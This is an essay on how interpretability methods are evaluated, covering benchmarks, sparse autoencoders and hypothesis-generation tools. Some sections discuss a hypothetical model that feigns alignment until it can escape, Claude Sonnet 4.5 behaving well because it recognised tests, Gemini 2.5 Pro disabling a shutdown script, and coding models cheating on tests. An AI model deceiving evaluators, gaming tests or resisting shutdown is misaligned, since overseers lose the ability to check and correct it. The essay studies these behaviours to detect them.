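The only team in the second track added non-linear functions to DAS. On Llama, the simpler of its two versions raised scores for facts about cities from 75 to 84 for continents, 58 to 70 for countries and 63 to 72 for languages. It did not help with the carry, scoring 53 against 54 for ordinary DAS.

The higher scores may not reflect variables in the model, because a sufficiently flexible transformation can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't have, by learning to compute it. The team used the non-linear functions only in training, which may limit the problem, but Arad and colleagues still want further checks that the new features belong to the model. The leaderboard, which remains open to new entries, can't provide those checks because it ranks entries by accuracy.

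### Why begin with mechanisms people already know

Prompting can't compete in MIB because it doesn't locate a mechanism. A prompt or fine-tuning may get a model to add correctly, but neither shows where the model computes the carry. A method can't rank first merely because it is the easiest way to get the model to do something. Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that an evaluation should match the claimed contribution, so by their rule MIB is a fairer test than AxBench of a claim to have found a mechanism.

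The drawback is that a win in MIB doesn't show that the method is useful for anything. Mueller and colleagues say they want to establish which localisation methods are best "regardless of downstream application". A good score belongs on the second of Casper's five tiers, since it means that predictions based on a hypothesis about the model came true.

The benchmark's team argues for settings with checkable answers mostly by describing the problems that arise without them. In an ordinary model, nobody knows the best or worst faithfulness that a circuit could have, so a CMD of 0.06 can be interpreted only by comparing it with other methods' scores. Nor can anyone measure completeness, which is whether a circuit includes every part that contributes to the behaviour. Removing the circuit and checking whether the behaviour disappears doesn't settle this, because removing only some of the right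 parts is often enough to break the behaviour. In the model with the known circuit, the team can check which edges a method got right. For the second track, they mainly chose hypotheses that earlier studies supported, and they admit that the models may not work exactly as these hypotheses describe.

This seems a sensible place to start, but the case would be more persuasive with more than one known circuit, especially since the methods that do well on that circuit already differ from those with good faithfulness scores.

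### What the scores would tell an auditor

The investigator examining the travel assistant doesn't yet suspect anything about San Francisco, so she could not use the leading method of either track. Looking for a circuit requires pairs of questions and two answers to compare, and DAS requires a hypothesis detailed enough to predict what each swap will do. Reading SAE latents could still give her ideas. MIB doesn't test that use, but the latents' weak results on known intermediate steps should lower her expectations somewhat.

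Once a customer complains about being sent to San Francisco, she can write pairs of questions, one that triggers the recommendation and one that doesn't. A method with a low CMD would probably find the parts of the model that account for the difference. CMD matters more to her than CPR because she wants to know what the model does, including any parts that work against the recommendation.

She would then have a list of components and edges, with no explanation of what they compute or why the habit exists. The list would hold for the kind of question she wrote. If the assistant also steers business travellers, it may do so through other components, and her score would be no lower. If she disabled the circuit, the habit could return by a route outside it.

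MIB also provides little evidence about models that misbehave. In the second track, Mueller and colleagues drop every example the model answers incorrectly, although an auditor is mostly interested in those failures. They suggest explaining failures as a possible extension.

Suppose, finally, that she suspects the assistant of keeping track of which hotels pay a commission. She writes down how it might use that information, runs DAS, and finds nothing. Like Mueller and colleagues with the carry, she couldn't tell whether the variable is absent or is stored in a form that the method can't detect.

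## Proposals for which tasks should count as tests

A good score on MIB doesn't show that anyone can use the mechanism, and interpretability methods may score badly on AxBench only because its tasks suit prompting. Since 2025, researchers on both sides have tried to say which tasks would be fairer tests. Marks wants problems that ordinary training can't solve. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wants tasks that are proxies for safety goals, and lets any method compete. Others would judge interpretability by the decisions it changes, or think full understanding is worth pursuing long before it outperforms other methods on any task. All of these positions face the objection that if researchers may dismiss every lost comparison as the wrong task, nobody can ever show that their methods are useless.

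### Truth serum and alcohol

Marks worries that an interpretability finding may be an illusion, or may be true but not matter. His example of an illusion is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly determined an image classifier's answer. On a photograph of a bird, it may highlight the beak, the eye and the outline, which looks convincing. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues applied the technique to a network with random weights, which could not recognize birds, and got equally convincing maps. The technique was apparently doing little more than finding edges.

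Marks uses neuroscience to illustrate findings that are true but don't matter, though he warns that he doesn't know the field. Some neuroscientists have long hoped to produce a truth serum. As far as he knows, nothing they have come up with works better than alcohol. Their discoveries may be real and may even be leading towards the serum, but somebody has to compare the latest candidate with alcohol to learn how close they are.

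Marks's remedy is to use an interpretability finding to solve a problem that nobody can solve without it. A toy problem is enough, since the aim is to check the finding. But the goal must be stated without mentioning interpretability, as in "make this model more honest". MIB's tasks would not count, because their goals are of the form "find the circuit for this behaviour". The method must also win what Marks calls a fair fight, in which its rivals work under the same restrictions and include the best existing methods, even those the researcher hasn't heard of.

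Marks's example is SHIFT, which had to repair, without biographies of male nurses or female professors, the classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses. He accepted the point when he learned that deleting gendered words works about as well. He now says he will worry that SHIFT is "fancy token deletion" until somebody finds a task where SHIFT works and deleting words fails.

The weakness of a fair fight is that whoever sets the restrictions can choose ones that favor their own method. In what Marks calls a no-holds-barred contest, a rival could write synthetic biographies of male nurses, and Marks is sure that SHIFT would lose. He doesn't ask for this harder contest, because he thinks the fair fight already provides most of the checking. In his view, argument must partly settle whether the restrictions will ever hold in practice.

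### Problems that ordinary training can't reach

Marks supplies some of that argument in a second essay, *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* (2025). He argues that ordinary machine learning works well when a developer has a supply of inputs and some way of judging the outputs, such as labels or a grader, because the developer can then train the model until the outputs are good. He sums this up as "If you can behaviorally observe the problem, you can fix the problem." He doesn't expect interpretability to beat the best ordinary method when a behaviour is easy to elicit and detect.

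Steering a model with the help of example responses is one of his central cases, so his rule would predict AxBench's ranking. The rule also applies to the travel assistant once a customer has complained that it keeps recommending San Francisco. The company should probably just collect some bad answers and train the assistant to stop giving them.

Marks defines interpretability as "techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation." This excludes probes used only as classifiers. It also excludes reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, since that text isn't internal computation. Under this strict definition, interpretability gets no credit for linear probes in monitoring, which are among the most practical uses of activations.

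He thinks interpretability might be worth using when something prevents the developer from getting the right data or judging the outputs, which he calls a structural obstruction. Suppose all the chest X-rays showing pneumonia come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another. A classifier will probably learn to tell the hospitals apart, and fixing the data might mean moving sick patients between them. A researcher who could see what the classifier relies on might be able to remove the hospital cue without new X-rays.

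Sometimes the data exist but nobody can judge them. A coding model may cheat on its tests in ways too subtle for reviewers to catch, while representing internally that it is cheating. Someone with a working lie detector could apply it to the statement "this code contains no cheating". Marks admits that in every study of this kind he knows of, asking the model with a well-tuned prompt would have been a very strong baseline. He also warns that an investigator who presses a model for its secrets may get a false confession and have no independent way to check it.

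One result comes close to what he is looking for. Training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. Marks and his collaborators blocked the directions for unwanted concepts during training, without changing the training data. The models still learned to write insecure code, but they were up to ten times less misaligned than models trained in the standard way. Standard training makes no attempt to prevent the problem, though, so that figure alone doesn't show that the method beats other ways of preventing it.

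Marks concedes that trying harder to get better data is often simpler, and that outside research, people should usually try that first. With enough money, somebody could probably get the X-rays. He also admits that he starts from a set of tools and looks for problems they might suit, whereas an engineer would normally start from the problem. An obstruction therefore can't justify anything unless it remains after a serious attempt to remove it.

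### Two models that behave the same

No amount of money would remove the main obstacle in his argument. Suppose one model is aligned and another only pretends to be until it is certain it has a real opportunity to escape from the lab. The deceptive model may wait for evidence that is almost impossible to fake, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Seeing the factors would give it good reason to think it was in the far future, but no tester can supply them.

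The aligned model and the pretender are assumed to give the same output on every input that testers can produce. A test that uses only outputs must therefore classify both models the same way, so it is right about one and wrong about the other. On average, this is no more accurate than tossing a coin for each model, and more tests of this kind can't improve the accuracy.

Marks expects the two models to differ internally. The pretender is thinking about its real goal (paperclips, in his example) and about whether it is in a test. An aligned model might also consider whether it is in a test, but its behavior wouldn't depend on the answer. The pretender's output is a function g(x, t), where t is 1 if the model believes it is in a test and 0 if it doesn't. Every input in X produces t = 1. If a researcher can find where the model represents t, she can set it to 0 and observe g(x, 0). If one model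 then tries to escape and the other behaves as before, she has told them apart using inputs she already had. Marks lists this kind of intervention as a separate project, called artificial backdoor triggering.

Detecting a model that is pretending is a much better test of the safety claims for interpretability than anything in AxBench, because the set-up rules out the behavioural methods that keep winning elsewhere. But the test is hard to build because someone has to know the right answer. In practice, that means training a model to pretend, and such a model may be easier to catch than one that learned to pretend by itself.

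The two models may also be less alike than the experimenter intended. Marks offers the auditing game he helped build as a proof of concept, but acknowledges that some behavioural methods also worked well in it. Anyone building a benchmark on this idea should therefore run the behavioural methods first and keep only the pairs of models on which those methods do no better than chance.

### From 0 to 8 per cent

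Anthropic has already done something like setting t to 0 with a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before releasing it, the company ran its usual alignment tests and found a misalignment rate of 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

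Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) uses this as its leading example. Nanda's team had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks and wanted others to join it on more immediate problems. This problem was real, since developers can't easily write realistic tests for a model that recognises text written by language models. The tool was also simple, as the best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, despite all the work put into them.

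Steering may have caused the bad behaviour behind the 8 per cent figure instead of uncovering it, because the vector might contain something related to misconduct as well as to tests. Nanda's team doesn't think this happened, but says it is the thing to check. The result also depends on the choice of vector, since several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more willing to blackmail anyone. A researcher who kept trying vectors until the model misbehaved would learn very little from the final figure, so she has to choose the vector by how well it suppresses awareness of tests, without considering the misalignment rate.

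The team generally picks a "North Star", such as stopping models from acting differently in tests, and then a proxy task on a present-day model that should track progress towards it. Unlike reconstruction error and the other proxy metrics for SAEs, these tasks have an outcome somebody might care about. A proxy task is good if success at it would convince the researcher that she had got closer to the North Star. By this standard, the team thinks it wasted much of 2024 improving reconstruction. It learned far more from trying SAE probes on unfamiliar data.

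Researchers may also begin from curiosity, but only for a fixed time. The team aims for two weeks, after which they look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found. They may extend the time once. If they still have no task, they should drop the project.

Any method may compete, starting with the cheapest. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, the team began by reading the reasoning the model had written out. It seemed to be confused, because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and let itself be shut down. The team added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied. They never needed to look at its activations. (Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with that sentence.)

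This openness makes the programme hard to use as evidence in the dispute. The team uses prompting when prompting works best, so the programme can hardly lose to a baseline. When a method based on activations works better, as with Sonnet 4.5, Google DeepMind calls it a use of model internals rather than interpretability, because the purpose was control and not understanding. The team says it doesn't much care about the name, but the distinction should matter to people deciding whether to fund more work on understanding models.

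Critics have raised two objections to the proxy tasks. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a largely favourable review, objects that the programme gives researchers no way to notice when a task has stopped tracking its goal. The team does warn of this danger, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only models which write "I should lie now", and it recommends that researchers regularly try to break their own tasks. This advice is sensible but sets no threshold at which a task fails. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers can't pursue understanding and measured results together, because they will neglect understanding in favour of the metric.

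Lindsey's practice gives this second worry some support. He finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help while he is working, and the Sonnet result began with the question of what would happen if the team steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Nanda's team thinks he is unusually good at this sort of exploration and notes that he has early access to new models, where there is a lot left to find. It recommends that most researchers keep to the time limits.

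### Judging a finding by what people do with it

Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), propose a criterion that covers more than safety. They call interpretability work actionable if its findings guide people towards a goal outside interpretability, through decisions they would not otherwise have made. They grade it on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies the action, from "could inform safety research" at the low end to a procedure with implementation details at the high end. Validation is how well somebody has tested whether the action helps.

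In practice, Orgad and colleagues ask for much of what the benchmark side wants. They object to "grading on a curve", which means comparing interpretability methods only with each other, and want comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning too. They also want interventions to work without harming the model's other abilities. When an explanation is meant for users, they want researchers to test it with those users, as Doshi-Velez and Kim did.

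A funder can't tell from a new project's low score whether the project is useless or early, as one of their examples shows. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described a model's MLP blocks as a kind of memory that stores keys and values. The work recommended no particular action, so it scores low on both dimensions. Other researchers later used it to build methods for editing the facts in a model, and those methods score high on both. Orgad and colleagues accept that such exploratory work is essential. They also say they don't disagree with David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to action.

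The criterion is also least definite about safety. Orgad and colleagues argue that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what the model is optimising for. If they are right, safety work needs some interpretability method, but the existing ones may not be good enough. Orgad and colleagues themselves say that verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanism is a largely unsolved problem.

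Potts argues that interpretability has already proved useful by leading to better models. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find an image classifier that outperformed the best one known at the time. The discovery of induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue patterns from earlier in its text, led to better designs for a different family of language models. Potts would like the field to produce more improvements of this kind and to diversify away from safety.

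His definition is much broader than Marks's strict one. He counts the informal study of how attention behaves, which has guided many improvements to language models, as interpretability work, and concludes that there is very little room to say interpretability doesn't help. With a definition this broad, it is hard to imagine a result that would count against his conclusion.

He is more exacting about safety. He says he would have felt convinced if advanced interpretability had played a meaningful role in dealing with GPT-4o's sycophancy. The Sonnet 4.5 audit later that year looks fairly close to what he was asking for, if he would count steering as interpretability.

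### Understanding first

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI but writes here for himself, defends the aim that Nanda's team gave up. He compares behavioural testing to debugging a program by making it print messages, each of which gives a little information and may mislead. A proper debugger shows the programmer all at once how many of her assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future systems to look very different from present ones. A developer who knows why a safety method works, and not just that it works, may foresee when it will stop working, rather than finding out when it fails.

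One test of understanding that Gao favours is far harder than SAEBench's test of labels. Researchers write an explanation of when each feature is active, predict the activations from the explanation alone, and run the model on the predictions. For the bridge latent, someone given only the label "Golden Gate Bridge" would guess how active it is on every token, and the guesses would replace the real values. If the model performs as well as before, the label has captured what matters about the latent.

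Another of his tests is causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace activations with others that their explanation treats as interchangeable, and again check that the model still performs. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics Gao and his colleagues can devise, so they use weaker metrics and try to work up to the stronger ones.

In 2022, researchers explained how a small model does IOI, the task with Mary and John. Their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and it left out the MLP blocks. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To do so, the team trained new models that are easier to read, so it hasn't shown that the circuits of ordinary models are as simple. Gao hopes this line of work could lead to an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's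 2018 language model.

One reader of Gao's essay replied that full understanding is unattainable because a large model contains more detail than a person can keep in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer. This reader saw little reason to call the aim ambitious if it is reduced to good but fallible arguments. Another reader thought that simpler tools are limited because using a signal from inside a model to correct it creates an incentive to evade that signal, whereas deeper understanding may be harder to evade. This reader would call an approach promising if it could produce results in ten years.

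In the discussion of the DeepMind post, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued more generally for curiosity. He doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, and thought that asking for practical benefits within ten years steers people away from important discoveries. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more incremental work.

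Newton's theory is an awkward example to use in favor of postponing testing, because even without an application it predicted how planets move and would have failed if they had moved otherwise. Gao's metrics rely on much the same kind of test. Nanda's team also accepts a confirmed prediction as a proxy task, so the two sides are closer on this point than the titles of their papers suggest. But if a model ran perfectly well on predicted activations, that would only show that researchers understand it. They would still have to find out whether the understanding helps them catch a model that is hiding something.

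### When every lost comparison is the wrong task

Whether "that was the wrong task" is a fair reply when a method loses a comparison depends on how much the loss changes the odds that the method is useful for safety work. The loss multiplies those odds by (1 − p)/(1 − q), where p is the chance that the method wins if it is useful and q is the chance that it wins if it isn't.

When the task is to classify passages and labelled examples are plentiful, a probe will probably beat an interpretability method whether or not the method is useful for safety. The method's chance of winning might then be 0.1 if it is useful (p) and also 0.1 if it is not (q). The likelihood ratio for a loss, (1 − p)/(1 − q), is 1, so a loss should not change anyone's estimate that the method is useful. If ordinary methods face a real obstruction, p might be 0.6 and q 0.1. The ratio is then 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and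 a loss should lower an estimate of 50 per cent to about 31 per cent.

By the same numbers, a win multiplies the odds by p/q, which is 6 in the obstructed case and 1 in the other. So if a lost comparison was irrelevant, a win would have been irrelevant too. A good way to check a claim that a loss was irrelevant is to ask what the person making it would have said if the method had won.

By this standard, the probing results do count against SAEs for the people who ran the studies. Both teams had hoped SAEs would win and would surely have reported a win as good news. Marks had expected less, so he can change his view less without being inconsistent, though he too took the loss to mean that interpretability wins on fewer tasks than people had thought. Each time someone excuses a loss this way, the range of tasks on which the method might still be useful shrinks.

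The set of tasks that count as tests doesn't have to shrink to nothing, however, because people can always propose new ones. Marks expects that there are obstructions he hasn't listed. He published his rule after AxBench and the probing studies, so he can't claim to have predicted their results, but he can be held to the rule for later results. For example, if a prompt beats a method that relies on understanding activations at telling apart two models that were supposed to behave identically, he can't say that the task was one for ordinary training.

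| Proposal | Result that would count against it | What its supporters could still say |
|---|---|---|
| Marks | The method loses a fair fight on a problem with a structural obstruction | The obstruction turned out not to be real |
| Google DeepMind | A project finds no proxy task in the time allowed, or fails at the one it has | The project was bad, but the programme allows other methods |
| Orgad and colleagues | The recommended action does no better than prompting or fine-tuning | The work was exploratory |
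| Potts | None for the field as a whole | Analysis of some kind lies behind most improvements |
| Gao | Better explanations stop raising scores on his metrics | The research needs more time |

Marks's commitment bears most directly on the dispute because he names the problems on which the safety side ought to win and lets the other side use its best methods. Gao's metrics can give a bad result, and currently do, but they measure understanding and don't test usefulness. None of the five says how many failures would justify giving up on interpretability for safety. Nanda's team has come closest in practice by cutting back its work on SAEs after a comparison it had hoped to win.

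## Finding concepts that nobody named in advance

Marks would test interpretability on problems where ordinary training can't get the data it needs. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) make a simpler distinction in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They think SAEs may be weak at acting on concepts people can already name but strong at discovering concepts they can't. If so, AxBench and the probing studies tested SAEs on the task they are worse at, rather than on discovery.

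A familiar concept still counts as unknown here if the investigator can't say beforehand that it answers her question. For example, a newspaper editor knows what surprise is, but she may not know that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks. Discovery tasks require finding the concept, whereas detection and steering tasks specify it at the start.

### Does the line hold?

Peng and colleagues classify concept detection, steering and unlearning as negative results for SAEs. They classify generating hypotheses about text, and Anthropic's study of how a language model writes rhymes and adds numbers, as positive results. They attribute the failures to the information that SAEs lose and to the fact that chat models are trained to follow prompts. They attribute the successes to the SAE's dictionary, which is rich enough to contain useful concepts and short enough to search.

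They also argue that mistakes matter less in discovery, because an investigator can check a label such as "mentions surprise" against the headlines without using the latent again. This check can catch false leads, but it can't reveal concepts that the SAE lacks or represents too poorly to stand out.

The position paper drew its distinction between known and unknown concepts after all the main results on both sides had come out, and two of its lead authors, Movva and Peng, had also led the work on hypothesis generation. Some results don't fit the distinction. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs have had growing success with known concepts, including the steering results of Arad and colleagues. And when Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find faults in their datasets, which was discovery by any definition, a plain probe found the same faults.

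Another possible explanation is that SAEs look good at discovery partly because they compete with weaker alternatives there. The negative studies compared SAEs with strong baselines that researchers had refined for years, while discovery has few established baselines.

### Who can enter a discovery contest

A supervised probe finds only what its labels describe, so an investigator can't use one to discover that surprise affects clicks unless she has already thought to label surprise. She could train a probe on the click data she has, and it might predict clicks well. But its single direction would combine surprise, videos, politics and everything else that affects clicks, and she would still have to work out what those factors were.

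Other methods can compete on equal terms. Clustering groups similar texts, and a language model can then name each group, but a headline that is both surprising and about a politician may have to go into a single group. Topic models describe each text as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a list of words that tend to occur together. Principal components are another option, but they are hard to name because most texts have some score on every component. A language model can also read some of the texts and suggest what distinguishes the popular ones.

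### Headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran such a contest in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. Their method, HypotheSAEs, first turns each text into 1,536 numbers with an embedding model. They train a small SAE on these embeddings, with between 32 and about 4,000 latents depending on the dataset. A regression then predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and they adjust the penalty until 20 latents remain. GPT-4o compares texts that activate a latent strongly with texts that activate it weakly, and describes the difference.

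The final test uses only the descriptions, not the latents. GPT-4o-mini marks whether each description applies to each new text, and a second regression tests which descriptions still predict the outcome. This is a sensible way to score discovery, because the descriptions are what a person learns from the method.

Movva and colleagues also prove how much can go wrong between a latent and its description. Let Y be an outcome between 0 and 1, let Z be 1 when the latent is active, and let Ẑ be 1 when the description applies. The separation score is the difference the concept makes to the average outcome:

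S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|.

The description's score can't differ from the latent's by more than

(1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0]),

where precision is how often the latent is active when the description applies, and recall is how often the description applies when the latent is active.

Suppose a latent is active on a tenth of headlines, and 60 per cent of those do well compared with 40 per cent of the rest, so S(Z) is 0.2. If the description also applies to a tenth of headlines, and its precision and recall are both 0.95, the bound is 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06. The success rate of headlines that fit the description must then be at least 14 percentage points higher than that of the rest. If precision and recall are both 0.8, the bound is 0.22, which is larger than S(Z), so headlines that fit the description might do no better than the rest.

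The choice of label made a large difference. Movva and colleagues generated ten labels for each latent on restaurant reviews. The best-fitting labels together explained 76 per cent of the variation in ratings, and the worst-fitting ones explained 61 per cent. For one latent, "disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" predicted ratings, while a vaguer label about managers responding to complaints barely predicted them.

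The three real datasets were pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy had shown to readers at random, Yelp restaurant reviews with star ratings, and speeches from the 2005–07 US Congress with the speaker's party. The table gives the number of descriptions, out of 20, that predicted the outcome on new texts when all 20 were in the same regression. The figure after each count measures how well the 20 descriptions together predicted the outcome, using AUROC for headlines and speeches and the share of variation explained for reviews.

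| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) | 45 |
| NLParam, a network trained on the outcome | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) | 24 |
| BERTopic, clustering | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) | 23 |
| HypoGeniC, a language model reading examples | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) | 20 |

NLParam is a probe adapted for discovery. It learns a few features that predict the outcome, and a language model then tries to name them. Movva and colleagues think their SAE does better because it learns its features without using the outcome and so covers a wider range.

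The concepts also captured information that simpler text analysis had missed. Counts of known partisan phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61, and adding 33 concepts from a longer run of HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74. On headlines, all 15 concepts still predicted clicks after the team controlled for five hypotheses from an earlier study that used a language model.

The counts exaggerate the variety somewhat, since four of the 15 successful concepts for reviews are about staff behavior. The comparison was also uneven, because GPT-4o wrote the descriptions for HypotheSAEs while HypoGeniC used the weaker GPT-4o-mini to propose its hypotheses. But Movva and colleagues allowed the competing methods budgets up to 50 times as large. On the speeches, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and $1.29, compared with nearly ten hours and $11.02 for HypoGeniC.

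Clustering came closer to HypotheSAEs in tests where the team knew the correct topics beforehand. In one, they marked Wikipedia articles as positive if they belonged to any of five topics, then tested how well each method recovered those topics. HypotheSAEs found two exactly, hurricanes and episodes of *The Simpsons*, and came close on the other three. Its average F1 was 0.58, against 0.48 for clustering and 0.15 for each of the other two methods. On a similar test with bills before Congress, it led clustering by only 0.67 to 0.65. Clustering had cost 19 cents to run on the speeches.

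Peng and colleagues add that HypotheSAEs beat choosing features directly from the embeddings, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The first comparison matters more for the argument about SAEs because it changes only the SAE step.

### A confound that new data could not reveal

The phrase "I ask unanimous consent" tops the HypotheSAEs list for Republican speeches. Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, explain that this is misleading because members of the majority party use this procedural phrase most, and 95 per cent of the speeches in their data came from sessions with a Republican majority. Once they controlled for the session, the phrase stopped predicting party, and in sessions with a Democratic majority the effect reversed.

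Movva and colleagues tested the phrase on held-out speeches, but those came from the same Congress and had the same confound. Mueller and colleagues ran into a similar problem with the carried digit. Testing on new data can expose a false explanation only if it and the true explanation predict different results on that data.

Sengupta and colleagues caught the error with ExperiGen, their system of two language-model agents. One agent proposes a hypothesis, and the other chooses what to measure, writes and runs the statistical tests, and reports the results. The first agent then refines or drops the hypothesis. Because the agents can write code, they can also find patterns that a latent for a single text could not represent. For example, in an online forum where people ask others to change their minds, being among the first to reply roughly doubled the success rate, from 9.5 to 19.9 per cent.

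ExperiGen predicted outcomes better than HypotheSAEs on all ten tasks. With GPT-4o making the predictions, ExperiGen scored 79.4 per cent on the speeches and 77.5 on the forum, while HypotheSAEs scored 73.9 and 59.2. HypoGeniC also beat HypotheSAEs on eight of the ten familiar test sets, tied on one, and lost only on the speeches, nearly the reverse of what Movva and colleagues found. In this comparison, the same open model, Qwen3-32B, proposed the hypotheses for every method. Several of the datasets also had fewer than 1,000 examples, which may be too few for an SAE to learn from. HypotheSAEs did best against HypoGeniC on the largest dataset.

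These scores measure prediction, which is only part of discovery. When Sengupta and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for the answer, it beat HypotheSAEs on eight of the ten tasks without identifying which concepts matter. Their measure of false leads is more relevant. Data scientists who reviewed the hypotheses by hand rejected fewer than 5 per cent of ExperiGen's and 20 to 25 per cent of those from earlier methods. The team was testing its own system against rivals, as Movva and colleagues had done, so neither ranking is reliable until someone without a competing method repeats the comparison.

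SAE users can adopt part of the remedy. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) points out that HypotheSAEs can use any statistical model for its selection step, so a researcher can control for the session there. She still has to think of controlling for the session, whereas ExperiGen's agents identified it on their own. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), an economics paper, also combines generating many hypotheses with formally testing them.

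### Ten odd texts among a thousand

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the study most favourable to SAEs when they are compared with direct reading. Its authors include Smith and Nanda, who had reported DeepMind's negative result on harmful requests. The team runs texts through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and records which of an SAE's 65,536 latents are active. The texts can come from any source, including other language models.

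To find unexpected combinations, Jiang and colleagues look for pairs of latents that occur together more than chance would predict. They use normalised pointwise mutual information,

NPMI = log[p(i, j) / (p(i)p(j))] / −log p(i, j),

where p(i) is the share of texts with latent i and p(i, j) the share with both. Suppose that in 1,000 texts, ten are in Croatian and 40 are full of emojis, including all ten Croatian ones. Then p(i, j) is 0.01, the ratio in the first logarithm is 0.01/(0.01 × 0.04) = 25, and NPMI is log 25 / log 100, or 0.70. The maximum is 1. The team discards pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because nobody needs to be told about those.

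They tested this by adding ten texts with planted patterns to 990 ordinary ones. One pattern was Croatian with many emojis, and another was the rules of baseball written in slang. The SAE recovered the patterns. A language model given all the texts and asked to find unexpected correlations sometimes found the patterns and sometimes missed them, depending only on the order of the texts.

SAEs also did well at describing how two collections of text differ. The team compared several chatbots' answers to the same questions, had each method propose up to ten differences, and used a language model to verify them. The SAE found larger differences on average, and the alternatives, in which a language model read the answers in pairs, cost two to eight times as much. One difference was that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models.

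This is better evidence for the position paper than its own examples, because the SAE outperformed a language model reading the text and the team knew the right answers in the planted test. But asking a model for correlations in one long prompt is a much weaker method than using ExperiGen's agents, which could have counted emojis by language. No one has yet tested SAEs and agents like these on the same planted facts.

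The investigator of the travel assistant could compare collections by putting the same questions to a second assistant and looking for latents that are active more often on the first assistant's answers. The "San Francisco" latent would probably rank near the top, even though she had never suspected it. Counting words would also reveal it, with very little effort. The SAE should have more of an advantage when a habit isn't tied to particular words, for example if the assistant described one chain's hotels a little more warmly than the others.

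She would also need the right latents. Jiang and colleagues used labels for 61,521 of the 65,536 latents, and they think the rest may be missing because the SAE's developer, Goodfire, had removed many harmful features. Someone looking for dangerous behaviour would want those features.

### Rhymes and sums inside a model

All of this work analyzes text and doesn't use the activations of the model under investigation, so an SAE could be excellent at it without revealing anything about that model beyond its outputs. The other half of the positive case, the Anthropic study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, does examine the model's internals.

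Peng and colleagues describe a couplet that the model wrote, in which the first line ends with "grab it" and the second with "a starving rabbit". A model could write most of the second line and then search for a rhyme, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it, and the finished couplet would look the same either way.

Lindsey's team looked at which features were active just after the first line, before the model had written any of the second. One responded to words rhyming with "it", and another to "rabbit". This suggested that the model had already settled on an ending, and the team then intervened on the features to confirm it. The label has to be precise for this to work. If the feature had responded to animals in general, it would have been hard to tell whether the model was planning a rhyme. (The features came from a close relative of SAEs.)

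A probe trained on activations from the ends of first lines could have tested the idea, but only once somebody had it.

The same study examined how the model adds 36 and 59. It found one feature for a units digit of 5 and another for adding a number near 40 to one near 50, which together give 95. Mueller and colleagues had looked for a carried digit in two other models and hadn't found one. The Anthropic result shows what a search without a hypothesis can find when the obvious hypothesis fails, though it doesn't show that those two models also add this way.

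### Four findings about released models

In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering against awareness of tests made the model misbehave more often. The audit mostly used a concept the investigators already had, because the model had been mentioning tests in its answers.

Jiang and colleagues provide a case closer to true discovery. They studied 10,000 training examples from Tulu-3, an openly released model with public training data. Latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompt tended to occur with a latent for "hope" in the response, and the responses contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The trained model also used the phrase on new prompts that the team wrote, especially when a problem had several parts and a named character. It did so to some extent on coding questions too. A related model without this training never used the phrase.

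The team's baseline language model missed the pattern. Counting repeated sentences would probably have revealed the phrase, but would not have revealed the triggers so easily. The team found in Tulu-3's documentation that the phrase came from an instruction given to the model that generated the data.

| Finding | Did the outputs already suggest it? | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves worse when steered away from awareness of tests | Yes, it mentioned tests | Anthropic, by steering; Google DeepMind discussed possible errors |
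| Tulu-3 says "I hope it is correct" after certain prompts | The phrase was visible, its triggers less so | Jiang and colleagues, with new prompts |
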